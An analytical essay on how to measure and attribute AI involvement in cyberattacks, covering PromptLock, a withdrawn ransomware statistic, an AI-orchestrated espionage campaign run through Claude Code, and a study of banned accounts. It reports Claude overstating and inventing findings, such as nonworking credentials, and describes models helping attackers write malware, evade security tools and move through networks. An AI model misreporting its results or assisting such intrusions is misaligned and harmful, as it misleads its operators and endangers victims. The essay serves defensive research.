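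The PromptLock ransomware that ESET announced was a research prototype built by a doctoral student and his colleagues at New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which was built to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. The team had uploaded the program themselves, according to an update to Infosecurity Magazine's story. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a page from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its post saying that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples, but maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description of the program is reasonable, but a reader could easily take it to mean that someone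 had attacked a victim with it.

The experiment also covered only part of an attack. Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker had already infected the machine, and they left out evading security software, spreading through a network and negotiating the ransom. Within those limits, they found that freely available models could write working parts of the ransomware and carry the attack from one stage to the next.

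PromptLock shows that the question "was the model essential?" can have several answers. The program could do nothing without a model, but its makers designed it to work with many different models, so no single one was essential. AI is also not essential to the crime, since criminals have been extorting people with ransomware since 1989.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

In April 2025 a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two co-authors from the company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", but the body makes a different claim, that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) came from gangs that use AI.

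The 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight gangs. Siegel and colleagues labelled each gang "AI-enabled" and then counted everything it did. They didn't check individual attacks for AI, so a gang that once used a chatbot to translate an email would count the same as one that used AI in every attack. The labels themselves rest on these sources:

| Gang | Attacks counted | Source cited for the gang |
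|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat, BlackBasta | 1,707 | A US government overview of each gang |
| Akira | 314 | A web page warning that Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| Cactus | 93 | A security firm's account of how it detected an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | A page about an attack on one company |
| Funksec | 74 | A security firm's report on a gang "powered by AI" |

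Judging by the titles, only the Funksec source is about a gang that was already using AI. Funksec accounts for 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks. The Akira source is a prediction about 2025, and the attacks it supposedly explains happened earlier.

Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the total of all recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures for ten "AI associated" gangs in another of their tables. Those ten are the eight gangs above plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The 80.83% is therefore almost certainly the eight gangs' share of attacks by these ten, excluding every other ransomware gang. Because the table describes all ten as AI-associated, the same method could have produced 100%.

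Elsewhere the paper infers the use of AI from how attackers behave. It says that LockBit's software uses AI models to choose when to strike, often at night, at weekends or on holidays. People can choose those times without AI, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was used. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered malware.

News coverage stated the claim more strongly. In September, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), he said that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI but gave no evidence, and that many gangs he monitored did not use it. He also pointed out that Emotet,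 one of the paper's examples, had not existed for years. According to Techzine, he thought the paper looked more like marketing than science. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's method.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised an update. An article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has an editor's note saying that references to the paper have been removed. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". Finding a way to measure it is a good aim, but the paper had already reported a figure for it, given to two decimal places.

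### The "marked rise" in Britain

By autumn 2026 there was much better evidence that criminals were using AI to attack real targets, but it was still hard to say how often. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let AI agents carry out the steps of an attack, though their makers originally intended them for authorised security testing. The NCSC named six and said one, Artex, was getting the most attention.

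The claim therefore rests on incidents that organisations reported, and it is far more specific than the 80% figure because it names particular tools. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that attackers tried one internet-facing service after another "in quick succession", and that some got inside networks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published eight days before the NCSC's statement, also describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents. That makes the general trend quite believable. But Martin gives no number of incidents for any month, and doesn't explain how the victims knew which tool the attackers had used.

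Three weeks earlier, however, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials predicted a surge but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of known software flaws. The experts may have been working from older data. AI-assisted attacks could also rise while the total stays about the same, if existing attackers are switching tools. A count of AI-assisted attacks alone can't rule out this kind of substitution.

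The NCSC said that the AI agents were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave typical attackers "no new capability", but it also described "an uplift in capability" because the agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run. The advice for defenders is the same either way, because the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### The jump in Japan

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), counts 166 reports from businesses in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. There were 1,256 reports in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

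These are reports of breaches, and the commission's table has no column for AI. The link to AI comes from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which says that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered with the help of artificial intelligence tools". It doesn't say who thinks so or why, except that such tools are good at finding weaknesses. The guess may well be right, given what the NCSC was seeing at the same time, but anyone who cites the 830 reports as evidence of AI-assisted hacking is relying on it.

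The reports don't match attacks one to one, either. The commission warns that a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event, and that its preliminary figures may change. The figures include suspected leaks and exclude reports made through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms companies.

On 13 November, hackers breached KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, affecting about 2,200 of its business customers, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every affected company had to file a report, this one attack would have generated more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. It came too late to explain October's jump, but smaller breaches of shared services could explain part of it. Jiji Press cites a private survey that found 52 breaches at providers of such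 services in November, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

The Japanese government was preparing emergency measures when Xinhua reported the figures. To decide whether to start with contractors or with companies' own systems, the government would need to group the reports by attack. Knowing whether AI was involved would help much less.

### Grading the evidence

These cases, together with the FortiGate campaign, suggest a rough order for the evidence that an actor used AI, from strongest to weakest:

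| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's usage logs | What the actor asked for, and what the model did or refused | Outsiders can rarely check them |
| Calls to a model inside captured malware | That the program uses AI, and often which model | They don't show who made it or whether anyone attacked with it |
| Traits of the code or text | That AI may have helped to write it | Legitimate programmers use AI too, and people can write in the same style |
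| The actor's boast | That the actor wants people to believe AI was involved | Criminals lie to attract customers and frighten victims |
| Speed or volume | That something about the attacks has changed | More attackers, ordinary automation or double counting could explain it |

The notes that AWS found on the FortiGate intruders' server belong near the top, because the intruders were not writing for an audience.

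Reports based on a provider's logs can still be hard for outsiders to check. Security experts complained that Anthropic's 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign left out details they needed to judge AI's contribution, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logs can also mislead readers about a user's intent. Raz and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because providers would have blocked their requests or suspended their accounts. If they had used one, its logs might have looked just like those of a criminal building ransomware.

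Often there will be no provider logs, because an actor who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves none. The NCSC says that attackers are combining the new frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so the best kind of evidence may be missing from many of the cases that matter most. A database that accepted only provider logs would make commercial models look responsible for nearly all misuse.

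Intelligence analysts have long separated some of these problems by rating the source and the information independently. The Admiralty code, which NATO and many security teams use, rates the source's reliability from A to E and how likely the information is to be true from 1 to 5. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. The 80% claim would have had a fairly good letter, since it came from a well-known university, but a bad number. Many readers seem to have judged how likely the claim was to be true by the reliability of its source.

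The code works best when analysts apply it to one claim at a time. ESET's claim that PromptLock called an AI model deserved a 1 once the NYU team had confirmed it. The same announcement also prompted the idea that criminals had built PromptLock, a claim that would have deserved a 6 that day. The order in the table above doesn't replace the letter, because a provider with excellent logs may have a commercial reason to present them in a certain way.

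Analysts also distinguish how probable something is from how much confidence they have in the evidence. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On the British government's standard scale, that means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The judgement is about attackers in general, so it doesn't mean any particular breach has an 80% chance of involving AI.

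### Why "AI involved: yes or no" is a bad field

PromptLock, the FortiGate campaign and the attacks the NCSC describes would all get a "yes". Every LockBit attack would too, if an editor trusted the withdrawn paper. Someone deciding what to defend or which accounts to close would learn almost nothing from that answer.

A yes-or-no field for whether AI was "involved" doesn't distinguish between very different tasks. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes extortionists who use AI to put more pressure on victims during negotiations. A network defender who saw only "yes" might look for AI in the break-in, when it was used after the data had been stolen. The field should record what the AI did in a single attack, rather than across all of a gang's attacks.

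A yes-or-no field also can't record that nobody checked. Suppose a database holds 1,000 breaches, and investigators have examined 100 of them and found AI in 30. If editors enter "no" for the rest, AI appears in 3% of breaches. If they count only the examined cases, it appears in 30%. The 30% could be far too high if investigators chose cases that already looked AI-made, and the 3% could be far too low if AI was common in the other 900. Adding "unknown" as a third value would at least let readers see that 900 cases are unexamined. A separate field for the type of evidence would help them judge how much to trust the findings on the other 100.

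Records also need a separate field for the type of event. A *prototype* is a program built to show that something is possible, without attacking a real target. A *test* is an attack on a system whose owner has agreed to it. *Criminal use* is an attack or attempted attack on someone who hasn't agreed to it. The field must describe the event rather than the software, because the same software can appear in all three. For example, someone hired to test a company's defences can legitimately use Artex or a similar framework, which a criminal could also use to break in.

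The OECD's monitor recorded PromptLock fairly accurately. Its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), states that nobody had deployed the program maliciously and that it had caused no harm. PromptLock is therefore at most a hazard by the OECD's definitions, so a security team searching for prototypes of new malware would have to read through many unrelated hazards to find it. The search would be useful because Raz and colleagues published signs of the program's activity that could help defenders detect similar attacks.

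Mislabelling a prototype as criminal use also makes the historical record wrong. A database that listed PromptLock as a crime could date the start of AI-run ransomware attacks to August 2025, even though the program had never been used to attack anyone. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later found malware that calls language models in real attacks.

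## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against organisations, a case it describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for actors who abuse AI) and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

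The case became famous for Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Critics spent the following weeks arguing about whether that was true, new or important.

### How people and the model divided the work

The operators had built a software framework for running attacks through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run programs. After a person entered a target, copies of Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested possible ways in. They wrote up their findings and waited for a person to approve the break-in. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out what each one opened, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. People decided whether to use the stolen credentials to go further, and which data to keep. Anthropic's blog post of the same name (2025) put the number of important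 human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

Anthropic estimated how long two parts of the operation took. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

The group wrote little malware. It relied on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of its programming went into connecting them to Claude. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025).

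Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. By then the group had apparently passed its access to some networks to other teams. Banning accounts doesn't remove intruders already inside a network, so for those victims the warning probably mattered more than the bans.

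### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic has used the same percentage for several different quantities. According to the November report, AI did 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", and people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". Graham applied the figure to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, and to work "that previously required humans to do" in his spoken testimony. These quantities could easily differ. If Claude does nine short tasks and a person does one long one, Claude has done 90% of the tasks but perhaps half the work.

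In Anthropic's two examples, Claude's share of the time spent is higher than 90%. Pairing the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other gives a share of about 95 to 97%. But the examples leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. If they spent 300 hours on it, and the attacks then took 450 hours of Claude's time and 50 hours of theirs, Claude would have done 90% of the work of running the attacks but 56% of the work overall.

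False results make the count even harder. If Claude runs a scan and reports an invented password, it has completed a step, but a person has to check the password and discard it. Counting completed steps would credit Claude for its mistakes as well as its useful work.

Anthropic estimated the percentage from the speed, number and pattern of the requests it received. It could see what the group asked Claude to do, but it could not directly see work the operators did elsewhere. Its blog post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it is good evidence of automation, but it is much weaker evidence of what fraction of the whole job was automated.

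Anthropic also compared Claude's contribution to a team of people. Klein thought the work would have taken about ten people, and Graham's preliminary estimate was a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten out of eleven is 91%, so this is probably the same estimate expressed differently rather than separate evidence.

### Share of labour, orchestration and being essential

Even an exact percentage would describe only the *share of labour*, meaning how much of the work the model did. It wouldn't show how far the model directed the operation, or whether the operation needed the model.

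Two hypothetical operations each have 100 steps and a 0.30 chance of doing 100 units of damage. In one, the model does 90 routine steps, such as sorting files and writing summaries, which a rival model would do equally well. In the other, people do 95 steps and the model does five that neither the people in the group nor any other available tool can do.

| | Routine work | Specialist work |
|---|---|---|
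| Steps done by the model | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of success with the fallback | 0.30 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm | 0 | 30 |
| Is this model essential? | No | Yes |

A provider would prevent all the expected harm by cutting off the second group and none by cutting off the first, even though its model was doing nearly all of the first group's work.

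The table also doesn't show who chose the steps. In the routine operation, a person could type 90 instructions, or an agent could choose each step after seeing the result of the last. The model's share is 90% in both cases, but only the second is orchestration. An agent could also direct an entire attack in which the model's share was low because ordinary scanners and password crackers carried out most of the steps.

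GTG-1002 clearly used Claude for a large share of the labour. Claude chose many of its own steps within each stage, while people controlled the most important moves between stages. It is less clear how much of the remaining direction came from Claude. Anthropic described Claude as the "orchestration system" that divided attacks into tasks, but also wrote that the framework's logic tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases. If ordinary code written by the operators handled those transitions, conventional software did some of the orchestration that readers attributed to Claude.

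There is much less evidence that AI was essential. A state-sponsored group could plausibly have found ten skilled people, in which case Claude mainly replaced staff. It might still have let the group attempt more attacks than it otherwise would have. Graham told Congress that the case showed AI "uplifting dedicated, sophisticated groups", but he defined uplift as how much people benefit from a model compared with pursuing the same outcome without one. That definition includes saving nine salaries, which counts here as substitution.

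It is also uncertain whether the group needed Claude in particular. Graham thought the group probably chose Claude for its coding and agentic abilities, and that many other models "could soon" support such an attack. That suggests the alternatives were somewhat worse in September 2025 but catching up. A taxonomy that labels a model "essential" to an attack should therefore date that judgment, because the model can become easy to replace within a year.

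### Disagreements about the facts

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist known as djnn, who objected that little of the report could be verified. Anthropic hadn't named the tools, described the stolen information in any detail or explained how a response team could recognise an AI agent on its network.

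Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing they could use, at least for defenders covered by those agreements. It doesn't help outsiders check whether the campaign happened as Anthropic described it.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about a different group that it linked to China. Volexity gave technical details that other firms could look for, but it had to infer the use of AI from the attackers' nonsensical decisions, their pace and the variety of their campaigns. Anthropic had its own usage logs, but it published almost nothing that others could test.

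The attribution to China is similarly hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and Graham added that they took lunch breaks. These hours are weak evidence, since many employers keep them and a careful impostor could imitate them. The infrastructure is probably much better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein said there was more he couldn't disclose.

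Some critics found the attribution odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. Graham had a simpler explanation, that Claude was better at the job. Neither offered direct evidence of the group's motives.

Repetition can make the attribution look better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database lists *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) among 34 reports for a single incident, but a press article that retells Anthropic's account adds no independent evidence. MITRE ATT&CK also has an entry for the campaign, which lists about two dozen techniques and uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus", but the technique descriptions all cite Anthropic's report.

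Anthropic didn't need to know the group's nationality to ban its accounts, but governments may act on it. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner cited the attack as a reason not to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China. The attackers had used an American model, so the case doesn't directly show what those chips would add. Michael Coates, an investor and former security executive who testified at the hearing, argued that American companies can put safeguards on their own models but would lose that control if China had equally good ones. By that reasoning, if chip sales gave Chinese hackers a domestic model as good as Claude, Anthropic's bans would do little to stop them.

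Researchers also doubted the percentage itself. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, a security company founder, who asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they want when other users get obstruction and hallucinations. The attackers got hallucinations too, and most of their attacks failed, which partly answers his question. But Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't shown how often people had to intervene, how reliable the outputs were or which tasks AI had accelerated. Detailed logs could answer most of these questions.

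### Disagreements about what to call it

Nobody disputes that most of the attacks failed, but people disagree about what the failures mean. Some coverage obscured the failures. CyberScoop opened its article by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets.

If "a handful" means four, the success rate was about 13%. Nobody has published a figure for the same group attacking similar targets without AI, so we can't tell whether Claude raised or lowered the rate. Suppose ten people could attack ten targets and break into three, and one person with Claude could attack 30 and break into four. The success rate would fall from 30% to 13%, but there would be one more victim and nine fewer people to pay. A low success rate is therefore a fair objection to calling Claude a brilliant hacker, but it is weak evidence against the claim that Claude let a small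 team do more.

Critics also argued that the gain was not new. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and could already be detected. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, thought attackers could get similar efficiencies from existing frameworks and scripting. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considered the attacks themselves trivial but thought it important that the AI had largely orchestrated them.

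Wilkes and Mitrokotsa can both be right, because Wilkes was describing who chose the steps and Mitrokotsa what the group could have achieved by other means. An AI agent can direct an operation in a new way and still get no better results than a good set of scripts. A record could include both judgements if it had separate fields for orchestration and for whether the model was essential.

Mitrokotsa's claim is partly factual, so relabelling the case won't settle it. Scripts follow instructions that someone wrote in advance, whereas Claude could read an unfamiliar system's responses and decide what to try next. Researchers could test whether that produced more break-ins by giving similar teams the same tools, with Claude, another model or conventional scripts in charge, and comparing the number of successful intrusions per hour of human work. Without such a test, both Mitrokotsa's view and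 the view that Claude made the campaign possible are plausible but unproven.

The argument over the word "autonomous" is less about facts than about how much human involvement counts as substantial. Anthropic's blog post called the campaign the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein was more careful, telling CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Both descriptions are compatible with a handful of human decisions per campaign. It is more useful to record that people chose the targets, approved the break-ins, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take.

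If Beaumont is right that existing detections work against these tools, organisations don't need a new kind of defence for each attack, although they may need to react faster.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people understood the case, which is a good reason to want outside checks, but that interest isn't evidence that any particular claim was false. Anthropic also admitted in the report that its own product had helped spies.

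### What later evidence adds

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100, because of its orchestration, although its range of techniques was ordinary. The paper also reported that the victims included critical infrastructure, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in November 2025. But Guru, Moix and Klein all work at Anthropic, so their study can't serve as the outside check that critics wanted.

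By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. It added that publicly available agent frameworks reproduce much of the software such operations need. GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build that software, which Klein had called the hardest part, but a later group can download much of it.

The 2026 cases are also evidence for Anthropic's November 2025 warning that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks like this one. The 2025 campaign was not, because a well-resourced state group ran it. The 2026 cases don't show how common such attacks have become, since Anthropic publishes its most notable cases.

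Outside researchers have since found direct evidence of similar operations. Paganini (2026) reports in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* that the security firm Hunt.io found 2,431 of one group's files on an open server. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined another actor's session logs after an AI agent accidentally exposed them. That agent, which ran mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, independently looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them.

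These discoveries make it much harder to argue that AI agents are incapable of the work attributed to GTG-1002 in 2025, though they can't confirm what the group did. They also weaken the case that such work requires Claude. Banning a group like GTG-1002 in September 2025 may have forced it to use a noticeably worse model or hire more people. A group that loses access to Claude today can combine a downloaded framework with DeepSeek, so the same ban would probably prevent less harm.

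Anthropic has also changed its reporting. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, including some for a Russian espionage operation, so other organisations can look for traces of that operation on their own networks. The public still has only Anthropic's description of GTG-1002.

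## 832 banned accounts mapped to a catalogue of hacking techniques

GTG-1002 was an unusual group, so its campaign is a poor guide to what most hackers want from an AI model. The accounts Anthropic bans are better evidence. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had used Claude for, and gave each account a risk score.

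### How ATT&CK is organised

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, started ATT&CK in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its researchers were testing whether data from individual computers could reveal intruders already inside a Windows network. They needed a common list of what such intruders do, so that the people playing the attackers and the people trying to detect them could compare results.

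The catalogue has several levels. A *tactic* is an attacker's aim at some point in an attack, such as stealing passwords. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, such as copying the passwords stored on a computer, and a *sub-technique* is a more specific version, such as copying them from a particular part of Windows. A *procedure* is what an attacker actually did in a particular case. Techniques and sub-techniques have ID numbers. For example, T1587 is "Develop Capabilities" and T1587.001 is its sub-technique for malware. The tactics have no fixed order, because attackers' aims change as they go and few attacks involve all of them.

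A technique has the same ID whether the attacker is a teenager or an intelligence service. This suits defenders, who can watch for someone copying stored passwords without knowing who it is. But a list of IDs doesn't show how skilled the attacker was or how much damage they did. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, acknowledges that ATT&CK "does not attempt to describe incidents or their overall impact".

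MITRE revises the catalogue about twice a year, which complicates comparisons over time. Guru and colleagues used version 18, which had 14 tactics. The most common tactic in their data was "Defense Evasion", which covers hiding from security software and switching it off, and 84.4% of the accounts had used Claude for it. In April 2026, MITRE split this tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). Anyone who repeats the study with the current version will have to recode the old data before comparing the results.

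### What the accounts used Claude for

Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques each summary described and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, an average of nearly 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
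| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to make decisions inside someone else's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use models for the later, live stages. The difference between 560 accounts and 54 is too large to be just a result of how the accounts were classified.

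The 6.5% is the share of accounts that used Claude to move through a network, which security people call *lateral movement*. Some attackers will have used ordinary tools or another company's model for that step, and the figure doesn't count them. Others never got into a network at all. Anthropic also closed these accounts, presumably some of them while their users were still writing malware. As a provider gets better at closing accounts early, the late stages of attacks will appear less often in its records.

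The table is useful as it stands to a team building safeguards, because it shows which requests to look out for. Anthropic now automatically blocks some activities on its most capable models, including ransomware development and bulk data theft. A programme for verified security professionals handles requests that both attackers and defenders might make.

The table can't show how much Claude added. A request for malware gets the same technique ID whether the criminal would otherwise have bought similar malware from another criminal, used a rival model or given up. The malware row therefore mixes uplift with substitution in unknown proportions.

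### A score made by adding

Anthropic calls its risk score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. An account gets between 0 and 100 points, from three components:

- *Threat*, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled the user was, what threat intelligence there was about them and how they tried to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability*, up to 35 points, is about the model rather than the victim, despite its name. It covers how far the model could enable the harm requested, and how the user reached it. Claude Code and direct programming access score highest because they make it possible to automate actions.
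- *Impact*, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation.

Risk formulas in security traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack needs all three to do damage. Guru and colleagues add them instead, and give two examples to show why. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. In the other, someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to build working malware, but investigators find no victim. Multiplying would give both cases a score of zero, although Anthropic would want to know about both.

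If the accidental exploit scores 0 for threat, 1 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is 0 and the mean is 0.6. With the ARiES weights, the total is 0 + 35 + 24 = 59, well above the study's average of 46.8.

Addition is a sensible way to decide which accounts an investigator should look at first, although Guru and colleagues accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. But multiplication fails in their examples partly because they enter a zero where the value is unclear. If the threat were 0.1 instead of 0, the product would be 0.08, which is low but not zero. The same applies to malware without a known victim, since its potential impact is not zero.

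A single sum is much less useful to someone who wants to know about uplift. Here is the accidental exploit beside an invented case with the same total:

| | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who builds an exploit by accident | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 + 35 + 24 = 59 |
| Skilled criminal who gets minor help | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 28 + 7 + 24 = 59 |

A safeguards team should change how the model responds to people like the novice, because the model did nearly everything. Changing how it responds to the criminal would achieve little, and warning likely victims would be better. The team needs the three components, not just the number 59, to choose between these measures.

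The sum can even rise as uplift falls, because skill adds points under "threat" but a skilled attacker usually has less to gain from a model. The model's contribution on its own is closer to uplift, but it isn't the same thing, because it involves no comparison with using another model or no AI. In the earlier example of one attack, it might help an investigator estimate the 0.30, but not the 0.25 or the 0.10.

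The scale also has no room above GTG-1002, which scored 100 even though most of its attacks failed. A score of 100 requires full marks on every component, including impact, so a later group that did ten times as much damage could not score higher. Guru and colleagues attribute the 100 to orchestration, but none of the three components directly measures orchestration, and a state-sponsored group that broke into government networks would presumably have scored highly without it.

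### Skill, and the number of techniques

Guru and colleagues found that neither how skilled an attacker seemed nor how many techniques they used was much of a guide to their account's risk score. Security teams often use both to judge how dangerous attackers are.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, the number GTG-1002 used. This makes sense if the model supplies the techniques. Someone who asks for a program that steals files without being noticed may receive code that uses half a dozen techniques, and may not be able to name any of them. A long list of techniques is therefore not a reliable sign of an expert team.

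The finding about skill is harder to interpret. The score includes points for skill, so Guru and colleagues removed those points before correlating skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.08, so graded skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing skill from the score hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

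But Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, considering the expertise the work required, how capable the user seemed, how deep the capabilities went and whether the tools were custom-made. These factors mostly show what an actor can do with AI, whereas sophistication means what the actor has without it. A grader who saw the FortiGate intruders' custom tools but not their private notes could easily have overrated the intruders.

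Grading errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If only half of the variation in Claude's grades reflected real differences in skill and the rest was random error, the correlation with real skill would still be modest, at about 0.40 (0.28 divided by the square root of 0.5).

The choice of accounts could also have weakened the apparent link between skill and risk. If investigators notice an account only when its user is obviously skilled or the requests are obviously dangerous, the data will leave out unskilled users with harmless-looking requests. Including those users would make skill and risk appear more closely related.

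Selection might also explain why accounts that used Claude only through the chat window had about the same risk scores as those that used only programming access or coding agents. ARiES gives more points for programming access and coding agents, so the chat accounts must have scored higher on other factors. Perhaps investigators documented a chat account only when the conversation was especially alarming.

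Guru and colleagues describe skill as a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might provide, but the correlation of 0.28 is between skill and a risk score. Even if it were measured perfectly, it would not show how skill relates to uplift, which would have to be measured separately. An expert and a novice could both score 59, as in the table above, while the novice gained far more from the model.

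Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, almost 10 above the overall mean. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since an account earns points when the model could enable serious harm, as it could by helping an intruder move through a network. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing how the two were related, and the same precaution would be worth taking with lateral movement.

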